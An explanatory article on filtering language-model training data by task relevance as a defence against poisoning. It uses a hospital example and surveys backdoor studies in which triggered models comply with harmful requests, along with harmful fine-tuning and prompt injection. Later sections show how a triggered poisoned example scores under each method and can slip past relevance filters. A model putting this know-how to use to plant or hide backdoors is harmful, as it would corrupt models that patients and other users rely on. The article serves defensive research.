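# Filtering training data by relevance to the target task as a safety measure

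## Why off-task training data is treated as a safety risk

A relevance filter selects training data for a language model by giving each available example a relevance score, which measures how strongly the example bears on the target task. It keeps the high scorers and drops the rest. Developers have mostly used such filters to get better results from less training. Some researchers now also propose them as a safety measure, because data unrelated to the task can contain sabotage or harmful content, and a developer who leaves that data out avoids training on them.

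### Basic terms and a running example

In pretraining, a language model learns general patterns from a vast amount of unlabelled text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a particular task or field using data specific to it. Both definitions follow the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

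Suppose a hospital wants to fine-tune a pretrained model to answer medical questions. It collects example questions with answers, some from medical exams, some from health forums, and many from general-purpose collections that also cover cookery, programming and travel. This mixture is the candidate pool. Real medical models also use mixed data. For example, *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* combined seven public medical question sets with about 200,000 synthetic medical questions, and replayed general-purpose data during pretraining.

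The hospital also sets aside a few trusted examples, called the target set, to show what the task is. It might draw them from MedQuAD, which *Medical LLMs* describes as a collection of 47,457 question–answer pairs from the National Institutes of Health and other reputable bodies. The filter scores every example in the pool against the target set, using either the example's text or the change that training on it would make to the model. Examples with low scores are off-task.

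A poisoned example is one that somebody has planted to give the model an unwanted behaviour. Often that behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or the hospital's staff would discover it by accident. Researchers measure an attack by its attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the model shows the behaviour the attacker wants. For a backdoor, those test inputs contain the trigger.

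Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, built a backdoor of this kind into the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on harmful questions paired with refusals, an equal number of harmful questions that contained a trigger and were paired with compliant answers, and a varying amount of harmless data. The fine-tuned model refused harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and very little on their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. In pretraining, 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

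A filter has to reduce the absolute number of poisoned examples, which is a demanding standard. The hospital gains little by diluting them with clean data, and a filter that removes examples evenly across the whole pool helps only if it removes a large share of them.

Some poisoning attacks need much more poisoned data. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tuned models on patient notes paired with deliberately bad recommendations. GPT-4o recommended vaccination in 99.5% of cases after tuning on clean answers, but in 20.4% after tuning on poisoned ones. Its rate of recommending dangerous drug combinations rose from 0.5% to 60.2%. The damage grew with the poisoned share of the training set, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off only at around 75%. This is probably because every clean answer about a vaccine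 directly counteracts a poisoned one, whereas ordinary clean data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger.

Testing the finished model is a weak substitute for checking the data. On three standard medical benchmarks, Yang and colleagues' poisoned GPT-4o models scored within about seven percentage points of the clean ones, and sometimes higher. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the text in a popular pretraining collection with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to spread medical errors but scored as well as uncorrupted models on the usual benchmarks.

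### Malicious suppliers, malicious customers and accidents

A malicious supplier plants poisoned examples in data that other people will collect. Souly and colleagues consider the public web a practical route for this. They add that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have studied that route less. Someone who poisons a public data set may not know that a hospital will use it, so the poisoned examples may well have little to do with medicine. A supplier who knows the task, however, can write poisoned examples that fit it.

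Several AI companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads data, the company fine-tunes its own safety-trained model on it, and the company's servers run the result. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a malicious customer who uploads harmful examples to frame the company, which cannot easily deny liability for answers that its own servers send out. A relevance filter gives the company little protection if the customer also defines the task, because the customer can supply a target set that makes the harmful examples score as relevant.

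Huang and colleagues think harmful data more often gets in by accident than on purpose, because customers don't notice it or can't inspect what they upload. Relevance filtering is most likely to work in these cases, since nobody has designed the examples to get past a filter. One of the survey's experiments illustrates this by fine-tuning a safety-trained Llama2-7B on 1,000 examples that mix harmful question–answer pairs with SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. As the harmful share rose, the model gave more harmful answers, while its accuracy at labelling reviews hardly changed. Tuning on the film reviews alone left its harmfulness nearly unchanged. A filter that could tell review sentences from questions about violence would have removed the harmful examples without hurting performance on the task.

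That result is encouraging, but it comes from one narrow task in which the good and bad data differed greatly. Huang and colleagues also cite several studies in which fine-tuning on entirely harmless data weakened a model's safety training.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, which offers guidance for health systems, warns of poorly vetted and poisoned training data. It also describes indirect prompt injection, in which a retrieved web page or clinical note contains instructions that alter the model's behaviour. Filtering training data cannot stop this attack, which the guidance considers often more pressing than poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents.

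### The argument for the filter and what it assumes

The safety case for a relevance filter is that data the task does not need brings no benefit, but may teach the model behaviour or abilities that the developer does not want. The pool is too big for anyone to read through and check, so dropping the unneeded data should lower the risk with little loss in task performance.

Filtering by relevance is attractive because the hospital only has to describe its own task, which it can do better than anyone. It does not need a list of triggers or dangerous subjects. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, also points out that a smaller data set is easier to audit and less likely to contain harmful content.

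The argument depends on two assumptions, and either can fail without the other.

- **Harmful examples score low on relevance.** The filter never measures harm. It removes harmful examples only to the extent that they happen to be off-task. If the poison looks medical, the filter keeps it while discarding harmless recipes and travel tips, and the hospital ends up with a more heavily poisoned training set than the pool it started from.
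- **Behaviour outside the task comes from data outside the task.** If this were true, a model tuned on medical answers alone would change only in how it answers medical questions. Experiments in which narrow training data altered a model's conduct on unrelated subjects count against it. Pretraining counts against it as well, because the model arrives at the hospital with abilities that no choice of fine-tuning data put there.

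The claim of "little cost" is also open to some doubt. According to BlueDot Impact, a model that has seen some misinformation may be better at recognising it and helping users to spot it. The general-purpose data in a medical model's training mixture may similarly help the model in ways that no medical target set would reveal.

### From data minimisation to least privilege

The underlying idea is older than language models, since data protection law has long contained a principle of data minimisation. Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. The British regulator, the ICO, tells organisations to work out the minimum amount of personal data they need and hold no more than that. *SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a review of the principle's use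 in machine learning, notes that violations have led to fines of hundreds of millions of dollars.

*The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning* (2024) compares six data protection regulations from around the world and identifies two shared pillars, purpose limitation and data relevance. Purpose limitation means that an organisation collects data for a specific, declared purpose, and data relevance means that it removes data that does not serve that purpose. In machine learning, data relevance means keeping only data that contributes to the model's performance, which is nearly what a relevance filter does. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) makes an argument similar to the safety case for filtering. It treats minimisation as a risk-management measure because excess data creates needless risks, from hacking to unreliable inferences and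 dangerous decisions.

The comparison with data protection law is inexact. That law protects the people the data describes, and an organisation cannot leak a record it never held. Poisoned training examples are dangerous because of what the model learns from them, even if they contain no personal data. Deleting a personal record removes the privacy risk from that record, but deleting a training example removes the safety risk only if the model could not have learned the same behaviour elsewhere.

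Stephen Casper's *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (posted as scasper, December 2023) extended this idea from records to abilities. He argued that a model in a high-stakes setting should have only the knowledge and abilities its intended application requires, because safety training is brittle. Users keep finding prompts that get around it, and fine-tuning on as few as ten examples can undo it, so a harmful ability that remains in the model may resurface. This can't happen if the model lacks the ability. Casper thought limiting models in this way was especially valuable against unforeseen failures, including backdoors.

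Casper distinguished passive scoping, which makes a model incapable of anything except the desired task, from active scoping, which removes particular bad abilities. A relevance filter is a form of passive scoping because it keeps only the training data related to the task. Casper saw data curation as powerful and probably underrated, but he was wary of relying on it because models can probably learn bad things from data that seems benign, and a model trained on very restricted data may be too weak to be useful.

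Casper's argument supports the hospital less than it first appears to, because he described a developer who trains from scratch on curated data, so that the model never learns the unwanted material. The hospital starts with a model already trained on much of the web. Casper also reviewed evidence that fine-tuning only superficially changes what a model learned in pretraining, and that it is hard to make large models forget. Filtering the fine-tuning data can keep new problems out, but it does not limit the model's knowledge to medicine.

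*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, January 2026) proposes another way to get a narrow model. It applies the security principle of least privilege, under which each user or program receives only the access it needs, to the computation inside a language model. The method replaces each selected weight matrix with a sum of simple components in a fixed order, W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g, where each b is a column of numbers and each a is a row. The operator chooses g, the number of components to keep. Lowering g shrinks the set of computations the model can carry out, and raising it restores them, without changing the stored weights. On a small model, the method suppressed chemistry, or chemistry and biology together, with little loss in other subjects. Rauba and colleagues warn that clever prompting or later fine-tuning may recover what the method suppresses.

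Least privilege acts when the model runs and a relevance filter acts before it trains, but both rely on the assumption that removing what a task doesn't need does little harm. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, September 2026) tested this assumption by applying different restrictions for different users of one model. Restrictions that each did no visible harm could, in combination, damage both the model's fluency and its performance on subjects it was supposed to keep. When Vanagas and colleagues tested their chosen settings on held-out questions, the suppression of hazardous knowledge fell by half or more from its level during the search for those settings, and in cybersecurity it reversed. Data filtering is a different operation and may not behave the same way, but the result is a reason to measure the total harm from a cut on fresh test questions before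 calling it small.

### Relevance, quality and harm

Developers filter data for several reasons, and it is easy to attribute one filter's effects to another. A quality filter drops badly made examples. A harm filter drops examples that resemble or promote a known harm, whatever their task. The hospital's pool could contain examples that one filter would drop and another would keep.

| Example in the pool | Relevance filter | Quality filter | Harm filter |
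|---|---|---|---|
| A clear and correct guide to pruning an apple tree | drops | keeps | keeps |
| A harmless answer about hay fever that repeats itself and breaks off mid-sentence | keeps | drops | keeps |
| A polished answer telling a patient to combine two drugs that are dangerous together | keeps | keeps | drops |

The drug answer survives the quality filter only if that filter judges form, as many do. BlueDot Impact describes a typical design, a classifier trained on good inputs such as Wikipedia entries and bad ones such as spam. Fluent but dangerous advice resembles the good inputs. A quality filter that checked medical facts would catch it, but that is already part of a harm filter's job. Health-care data needs such filtering, and *How to Design, Create, and Evaluate an Instruction-Tuning Dataset*, a tutorial for clinicians, recommends removing any sample with harmful content.

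A harm filter, though, can only remove the kinds of content that someone has identified as harmful. Souly and colleagues also trained models to switch from English to German when a trigger appears. A poisoned example for that backdoor consists of some English text, an odd string of characters and a passage of ordinary German, so a search for violence or bad medical advice would not flag it. The hospital's relevance filter will probably remove the example if the text is about football, but may well keep it if the text is about diabetes.

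## Measuring relevance from text and embeddings

The least compute-intensive ways of scoring relevance compare an example's wording, or a language model's internal representation of it, with the target set. They are practical for pools of millions of examples because they skip working out how training on each example would change the model, which takes a lot of compute.

### Cross-entropy difference

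Moore and Lewis (2010), in *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, scored text with two small statistical language models. The task model learns from text that belongs to the task, and the general model learns from a random sample of the pool. Each model's cross-entropy on a passage measures how badly it predicts the passage, averaged over the words. The score is the difference:

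score = H(task model) − H(general model)

A low score means high relevance. The developer keeps every passage that scores below a cutoff, and chooses the cutoff that gives the best predictions on held-back task text.

The method needs the general model because the task model alone would favor text that is merely predictable. In an invented example, a sentence about insulin doses has a cross-entropy of 5 bits per word under the hospital's task model and 8 under the general model, so it scores 5 − 8 = −3. A line from a recipe has 9 and 6, so it scores +3. "Thank you for your question" is easy for both models to predict, at 3 and 3, so it scores 0. The task model alone would rank the thank-you above the insulin sentence.

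Moore and Lewis tested this by selecting from a news archive of 3.4 billion words and punctuation marks to model the proceedings of the European Parliament. They measured perplexity, a form of prediction error, so lower is better. Training on the whole archive gave a perplexity of 135. Selecting with the task model alone gave 124 using 36% of the archive, and selecting with the difference score gave 101 using less than 7%. Including the general model also helps when selecting data for modern neural networks. In *CoLoR-Filter* (2024), which also compares the losses of two models, small models trained on the selected data averaged 49.1 across eight tests, compared with 46.0 when the task model alone selected the data.

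Averaging the score over the words in a sentence is essential. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, Moore and Lewis found that the unaveraged score correlated strongly with sentence length (−0.92), while the averaged score had almost no correlation with it (0.04). Selection by the unaveraged score favoured very short sentences and was not significantly better than picking at random.

The method also needs the target set and the pool to differ. *Cynical Selection of Language Model Training Data* (2017) tries to improve on it, partly for this reason. According to its abstract, as quoted by the university discussion group Clippers in *Christian leads discussion of Cynical selection of LM training data*, if both collections come from the same distribution, every sentence scores zero, so there is no ranking. A hospital whose pool is already mostly medical would therefore learn little from these scores.

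### Importance weights over word counts

*Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (Xie, Santurkar and colleagues, 2023) replaced the two language models with simple word counts. Its method, DSIR, takes the target set and the pool as input and works in three steps.

1. It lists every word and every pair of neighbouring words in each text. A fixed rule, called a hash, assigns each item to one of 10,000 buckets, so unrelated words sometimes share a bucket. DSIR then counts how often each bucket occurs in the target set and in the pool.
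2. It gives each example a weight, which is the probability of the example's features under the target set divided by their probability under the pool. Because DSIR treats the features as independent, the weight is the product of the ratios for the individual features.
3. It draws examples at random without replacement, with chances proportional to their weights.

Suppose an example has only two features. One is 8 times as common in the hospital's target set as in the pool, and the other is half as common. Its weight is 8 × 0.5 = 4. If the only other example in the pool had a weight of 1, DSIR would have a 4/5 chance of picking this one first.

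Random drawing keeps some variety in the selection, but it also means that no example is certain to be left out. In practice, the draw comes close to a strict ranking, because a real example has dozens or hundreds of features, so the weights can differ by many orders of magnitude.

DSIR selected 100 million documents from the Pile, a public collection of 1.6 billion examples, in 4.5 hours on one 96-core machine. Xie and colleagues used data selected this way to continue pretraining RoBERTa, an older language model, for eight tasks, two of them biomedical. The average score was 83.8, compared with 82.6 for random selection and 83.5 for data experts picked by hand.

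The choice of target set made a larger difference. When Xie and colleagues used, for each task, the worst of the data selections made for the other tasks, scores fell by 6% on average and by 30% in the worst case. The hospital should therefore choose its few trusted examples as carefully as its method.

DSIR brings back the length problem that Moore and Lewis had solved. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) points out that each word or word pair adds the logarithm of its ratio to the score, and that these logarithms are negative on average across the pool. Longer documents therefore tend to score lower. Xie and colleagues largely avoided this by cutting their text into pieces of equal length, but question–answer pairs vary widely in length, so the bias could raise the score of a short poisoned example whatever its subject. Averaging the logarithms instead of summing them reduces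 the effect.

### Nearest neighbours in a representation space

Word counts don't capture the link between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings tend to get similar lists. Embedding methods use these lists to find the examples in the pool that are nearest to the target set.

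*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called RDS+. It passes each question and answer through a pretrained model and takes the last layer's list of numbers for each token. It then averages these lists, giving the token at position i a weight of i / (1 + 2 + … + L), where L is the number of tokens. In a three-token text, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Later tokens get more weight because the model processes text from left to right, so their lists can reflect more of the text. RDS+ then computes the cosine similarity between the averaged lists for each pool example and each target example, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

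Each pool example now has one score for every target example. Ivison and colleagues go through the target examples in turn, adding each one's nearest remaining neighbour from the pool to the training set, and repeat until the set reaches the desired size. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, found that ranking pool examples by their single best match consistently did worse than this method, and suggest that the ranking may favour examples close to only some of the target set.

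Selecting neighbours for each target example in turn has a drawback for safety, because it fills a quota without requiring a minimum similarity. For school mathematics, Ivison and colleagues used 8 target examples to fill a quota of 10,000, or about 1,250 neighbours per target example. If the hospital's pool contained only a few thousand medical examples, the same procedure would fill the rest of the quota with off-task ones.

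Developers can also use a separate embedding model trained to compare texts, which is often smaller and takes less compute to run. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) compressed the representations before comparing them and beat RDS+ by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points when selecting from 2 million examples.

### Ratings by a language model

A developer can ask a language model to rate an example's relevance as a number, using a prompt that contains the example, a description or sample of the task, and a scale. *Judging the Judges* (2025), which concerns document search, uses a four-point scale from 0, for a passage unrelated to the query, to 3, for one that is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer. In *LoRIF* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 used a scale of 1 to 5 to rate how closely retrieved training examples matched a query.

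A relevance rating depends on how the scale is worded. *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations* (2025) asked a model to rate samples of selected data from 1 to 10 for their usefulness to a target task. The prompt defines 1 as "completely irrelevant or harmful", which combines relevance and harm in one score. A hospital that used this scale could not tell whether a low-scoring sample was a travel tip or dangerous advice, and the rater would have no clear instruction for scoring advice that is both medical and dangerous.

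Ratings on a short scale also produce many ties. If a million examples score 4 out of 5, the hospital needs another rule to choose among them. Rating also takes a lot of compute, since a capable model has to read the entire pool. A small classifier trained for the topic may be a better choice. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) reports that such classifiers work better for search passages, but they need examples that somebody has already judged.

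### Masking tokens instead of dropping examples

All of these methods keep or drop whole examples, but a useful medical answer may contain a stretch of irrelevant text. *Explainable Token-Level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-Tuning Datasets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces XTF, a method that scores the individual tokens of each answer instead. XTF treats a token as noise if the base model gives it very little attention, if the base model already predicts it with more than 95% probability, or if it has little relevance to the task.

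To measure relevance, XTF averages the embeddings of the fine-tuning data to find the centre of the domain. It then looks up the embedding of each token without context and measures its distance to that centre. A clustering algorithm groups the tokens by score. The least relevant group consists mostly of spacing symbols, so XTF marks the next least relevant group as noise.

XTF then masks the noisy tokens. Normal fine-tuning adds up the model's prediction error over every token in the answer, and XTF leaves the masked ones out of the sum:

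loss = −Σ log P(token | question and preceding tokens), over unmasked answer tokens only

The model is not trained to produce the masked token, but the token stays in the text, so the model still uses it as context for later tokens.

XTF averaged 37.1% accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, across ten combinations of model and training method. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 30.4%, and a baseline that dropped whole examples averaged 31.4%. Relevance accounts for only part of the gain. In a separate experiment on three models and two subjects, masking by relevance alone raised the average from 30.7% to 33.3%, while all three tests together raised it to 40.1%. On the medical task, relevance masking alone added 5.4 points for one model, 1.1 for another and nothing for the third.

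Better evidence for working at the level of tokens comes from pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of a model while preserving related subjects such as biology. Their aim is the reverse of the hospital's and closer to that of a harm filter, but the choice between tokens and documents is the same. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than filtering documents did. In their largest models, replacing medical tokens with a placeholder hindered medical learning as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have, compared with about 30-fold for removing documents.

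Rathi and Radford distinguish this replacement from loss masking, which XTF uses. They warn that a model may still form useful representations of masked tokens because those tokens remain in its input. A developer who wants to keep content out of a model, not just improve its accuracy, therefore has reason to prefer replacement.

### Task performance compared with gradient methods

The main alternative to these low-compute scores is LESS, which compares the gradients of pool examples with those of target examples. An example's gradient shows how training on it would change the model's parameters, so LESS comes closer to measuring what the model would learn from it.

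Ivison and colleagues ran the largest comparison. For each of seven tasks, they selected 10,000 examples, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on them and tested it. The table gives average scores for two pool sizes.

| Selector | Pool of 200,000 | Pool of 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 |
| Embedding model (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 |
| Embedding model (NV-Embed) | 42.7 | 41.6 |
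| Hidden states (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 |
| LESS | 44.2 | not run |

Ivison and colleagues did not run LESS on the large pool because it computes gradients three times for every example, which would have taken more computation than they had available. By their formulas, scoring a pool with LESS takes 4.5 times as much computation as scoring it with RDS+.

The lead of RDS+ on the small pool comes mostly from one coding test of 148 problems, on which RDS+ scored 31.8 and LESS scored 19.6. LESS did better on mathematics and multilingual questions, and all results except the random baselines come from single runs, so the lead is less solid than it looks from the averages. The gain from the larger pool is more convincing because RDS+ improved on all seven tasks.

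Another of their results suggests that filtering can remove most of the data with little loss of performance on the target tasks. RDS+ selected 326,000 examples, about 6% of the large pool, to serve all seven tasks at once. The resulting model did about as well on average as one trained on the entire pool, although the tests covered only the tasks that the selection was designed to serve.

Newer comparisons are less favourable to embeddings. Nayak and colleagues varied how a method represents examples independently of how it picks them. They sorted a pool into ten bands by distance from the target set, trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band, and measured its prediction error on the target set. With LESS gradients as the representation, the error rose steadily with distance. With RDS+ or an embedding model, the relationship was weak, and on some tasks the most distant band gave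 the lowest error.

This weakens the safety case for an embedding filter, which assumes that low-scoring examples are of little use. Some of the examples the hospital discards as off-task may be as useful as those it keeps.

But lower prediction error did not always mean better answers. In the nearest band, the embedding model beat LESS on four of five tasks despite a much higher error. With larger training sets, LESS led on three of the five tasks, RDS+ led on mathematics, and random selection often caught up. When Nayak and colleagues switched to a different pool, RDS+ and the embedding model matched or beat LESS on task scores. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *DATE-LM* that no method was best across their benchmark and that simple baselines sometimes matched gradient methods.

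Methods based on wording have a mixed record. *Learn More, Forget Less* (2025) tested BM25, a search-engine formula that scores texts by the words they share, with more weight on rare words. BM25 scored below LESS in 17 of 18 comparisons across two models. DSIR did better in *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026), which selected a quarter of a pool of 2,000 medical exam questions to improve a model on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions. DSIR raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points, random selection by 3.3 and LESS by 2.1. With three runs per method and a standard deviation of 1.6 points for DSIR, its advantage over random selection could easily be chance. Every example in the pool was medical, so a topic-based score had little basis for ranking some above others.

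Jung and colleagues also selected data for IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions about the form of its answer. Random selection raised the share of prompts answered correctly by 3.5 points and LESS raised it by 2.2, while DSIR lowered it by 0.4. DSIR probably did worst because following instructions has no distinctive vocabulary, so word counts are little help in finding examples that teach it. A hospital would face the same difficulty in selecting data to teach its model to ask for missing details before giving advice.

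### How a triggered medical question scores

Suppose an attacker takes a genuine question about diabetes, adds an odd one-word trigger at the end and alters the answer. The trigger itself barely affects any of the scores.

Under cross-entropy difference, both models assign the trigger word a low probability, so the subtraction cancels much of its effect. The two scoring models in Moore and Lewis's experiment treated every word that appeared fewer than twice in the task text as the same unknown word, so they could not have recognised the trigger. DSIR would count two new features, the trigger and the pair it forms with the word before it. Each is assigned to a bucket whose ratio depends on which other features happen to share it. If those ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, a weight of 4 becomes 3.96.

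RDS+ averages over the whole text, so in a 100-token example even the last token contributes only about 2% of the average. A trigger in the middle can also alter the representations of the tokens that follow it, but this won't necessarily make the example look less medical. XTF scores only answer tokens, so it doesn't filter out a trigger in the question. A language model used to rate examples might detect the odd word, but a scale that covers only relevance doesn't call for a lower rating because of it.

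The altered answer is more likely to affect the score. Switching the answer from English to German changes the word counts a great deal, but removing "do not" from "do not take these together" hardly changes them.

Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and ranked all the data by its connection to known unsafe examples, using representation similarity and several gradient methods. The methods became substantially worse at picking out the unsafe examples when the harmless data also included safe replies to toxic requests, which resemble the unsafe examples. The hospital's filter measures similarity to good medical answers, but it has the same problem, because a dangerous answer about two drugs and its correction answer the same question in nearly the same words.

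## Measuring relevance from gradients

Two answers with nearly the same wording can teach a model opposite things. Gradient methods estimate what an example would teach by calculating whether a training step on it would lower the model's loss, or prediction error, on the target set.

### The effect of one training step

An example's gradient lists, for every parameter in the model, how fast the loss on that example would rise if the parameter increased. Training therefore moves the parameters the opposite way, in a small step whose size depends on the learning rate η. After a step on pool example z, the parameters θ are

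θ_new = θ_old − η ∇loss(z)

If the step is small, the loss on a target example z′ changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in the parameters. Substituting the step gives

change in loss(z′) ≈ −η ∇loss(z′) · ∇loss(z)

The dot stands for an inner product, which multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds the results. Suppose a model has two parameters, the target gradient is (2, 1), the pool example's gradient is (3, −1) and η is 0.01. The inner product is 6 − 1 = 5, so the target loss falls by about 0.05. A pool gradient of (−3, 1) would raise it by the same amount. If the gradients are at right angles, the inner product is zero and the step barely changes the target loss.

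*LESS* (Xia, Malladi et al., 2024) bases its selection method on this formula, which earlier researchers had used to find mislabelled training data. The two examples need not share a subject or a language. An example is "off-task" here if training on it would not reduce the target loss, whatever it is about.

### The influence function

The one-step formula leaves out everything that happens in the rest of training. An influence function instead estimates how the target loss would differ if the developer had left an example out and trained the model to the end. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, give the standard estimate:

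effect of removing z ≈ (1/N) ∇loss(target)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇loss(z)

N is the number of training examples, and H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. If the result is positive, removing the example would raise the target loss, so the example was helping.

The inverse Hessian converts an example's gradient into an estimate of how far the trained parameters would shift. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1), and the training loss has a curvature of 10 along the first parameter and 0.5 along the second. Dividing by the curvatures gives a shift proportional to (0.1, 2). The first parameter moves little because the rest of the training data constrains it tightly, and the second moves 20 times as far, whereas the one-step formula would treat the two alike.

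Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, measured the effect of including curvature in the prediction. They removed training images one at a time, retrained small image models, and compared the true change in loss with the predicted one. On a set of handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.47 with curvature and 0.17 without it.

The correction takes a great deal of computation. A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p × p entries, and inverting it directly takes on the order of p³ operations. Even the 135 million parameters that LESS trains in a 7-billion-parameter model would give about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ entries. Chen and colleagues avoid building the Hessian by solving for the correction to one gradient at a time. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum, which often isn't true of real training runs.

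### How LESS scores a pool

LESS drops the Hessian and adapts the one-step formula to language models. It has five steps.

1. **Warm-up.** The developer fine-tunes the model on a random 5% of the pool for four passes and saves a copy, called a checkpoint, after each one. This training uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original weights and add small trainable matrices. In Llama 2 7B, the adapters have less than 2% as many parameters as the model.
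2. **Gradients.** At each checkpoint, LESS computes a plain gradient for every target example. For every pool example, it computes the update that the Adam optimizer would make. Adam is the usual training algorithm for language models. It smooths each gradient with a running average of earlier ones and divides each entry by a running estimate of that entry's typical size.
3. **Projection.** LESS multiplies each of these long lists by a fixed table of random +1s and −1s, which shortens it to 8,192 numbers. Random projections of this kind roughly preserve inner products.
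4. **Scoring.** LESS takes the cosine similarity between each pool example's update and the target gradient, weights it by the learning rate at that checkpoint, and adds up the four results. If the target set has several subtasks, LESS averages the gradients within each subtask and gives the pool example its best score on any of them.
5. **Selection.** The developer keeps the top-scoring 5% of the pool and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on it.

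The warm-up is needed because the gradients depend on the model's state during training, which in turn depends on the data that the developer has yet to choose. Training briefly on random data approximates that state. In Xia and colleagues' tests, skipping this step removed nearly all of the benefit. Models trained on data selected with gradients from the base model, without the warm-up, scored 46.2 on average, against 46.0 for random data and 49.3 for the full method. Using one checkpoint instead of four gave 47.8.

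Switching from inner product to cosine similarity reduces a bias towards short answers. The gradient of an answer is an average over its tokens, and longer answers tend to have smaller average gradients. For BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, the raw inner product selected answers averaging 19 tokens and led to a score of 37.4, below the 38.9 from random selection. Cosine similarity, which ignores the size of the gradient, selected answers averaging 101 tokens and led to a score of 41.5. Some of the bias remains, since Nayak and colleagues found that LESS still picked shorter examples than embedding methods on all five of their tasks.

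### What LESS selected and rejected

Xia and colleagues used models that are now several generations old and a pool of about 270,000 examples. Besides BBH, they tested on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and TydiQA, which has reading-comprehension questions in nine languages.

| Test | Llama 2 7B: random 5% | LESS 5% | Whole pool | Mistral 7B: random 5% | LESS 5% | Whole pool |
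|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| TydiQA | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

Counting a third model, Llama 2 13B, LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons, by 0.6 to 3.7 points, and beat the whole pool in five. Xia and colleagues suggest that the whole pool contains data irrelevant or harmful to particular tasks. That would fit the claim that a developer can discard most of a pool with little loss in performance, but fine-tuning did not always help. Mistral 7B scored 62.4 on MMLU before fine-tuning, higher than after fine-tuning on any of the three training sets.

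Keeping a fixed 5% can also throw away good data. On a test of school mathematics, a model trained on the LESS selection scored 21.0, while one trained on the whole pool scored 30.5, because the pool contained far more useful mathematics than would fit in 5%. The hospital would also lose good data if a fifth of its pool were sound medical answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the model trained on the selection did better, scoring 48.0 against 44.0.

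LESS often selected examples that had little surface resemblance to the target. For a question in Bengali about a passage of Indian history, a word-matching method and an embedding method both picked Bengali examples of unrelated tasks, including hate-speech classification. LESS picked an English question about a passage on quantum computers, which also requires finding an answer in a text. In the hospital's case, LESS might keep a question about a tenancy agreement because it teaches the model to read a document closely. Keeping it would make sense for performance but would weaken any promise that the training set contains only medicine.

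Xia and colleagues also read the examples with the lowest scores. A negative score predicts that training on the example would make the model worse at the task, but these examples looked ordinary. They included a request for items that would be useful on a desert island and a question about where to find the nearest attic. The researchers found no obvious pattern that explained the scores. For MMLU, no example in the pool scored below zero, so dropping only examples with negative scores would have removed nothing.

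A low gradient score is not a sign that an example is harmful. The score is also hard to audit, because reading a rejected example does not reveal why the filter rejected it.

### A triggered example in three dimensions

Gradients have millions of entries, but three are enough to show how a poisoned example can pass the filter. Suppose the first entry represents skill at the hospital's task, the second a harmless side effect such as a change of tone, and the third a harmful behaviour. Each example's vector gives the direction in which training on it would move the model. The target set contains only good medical answers, so its vector is (1, 0, 0).

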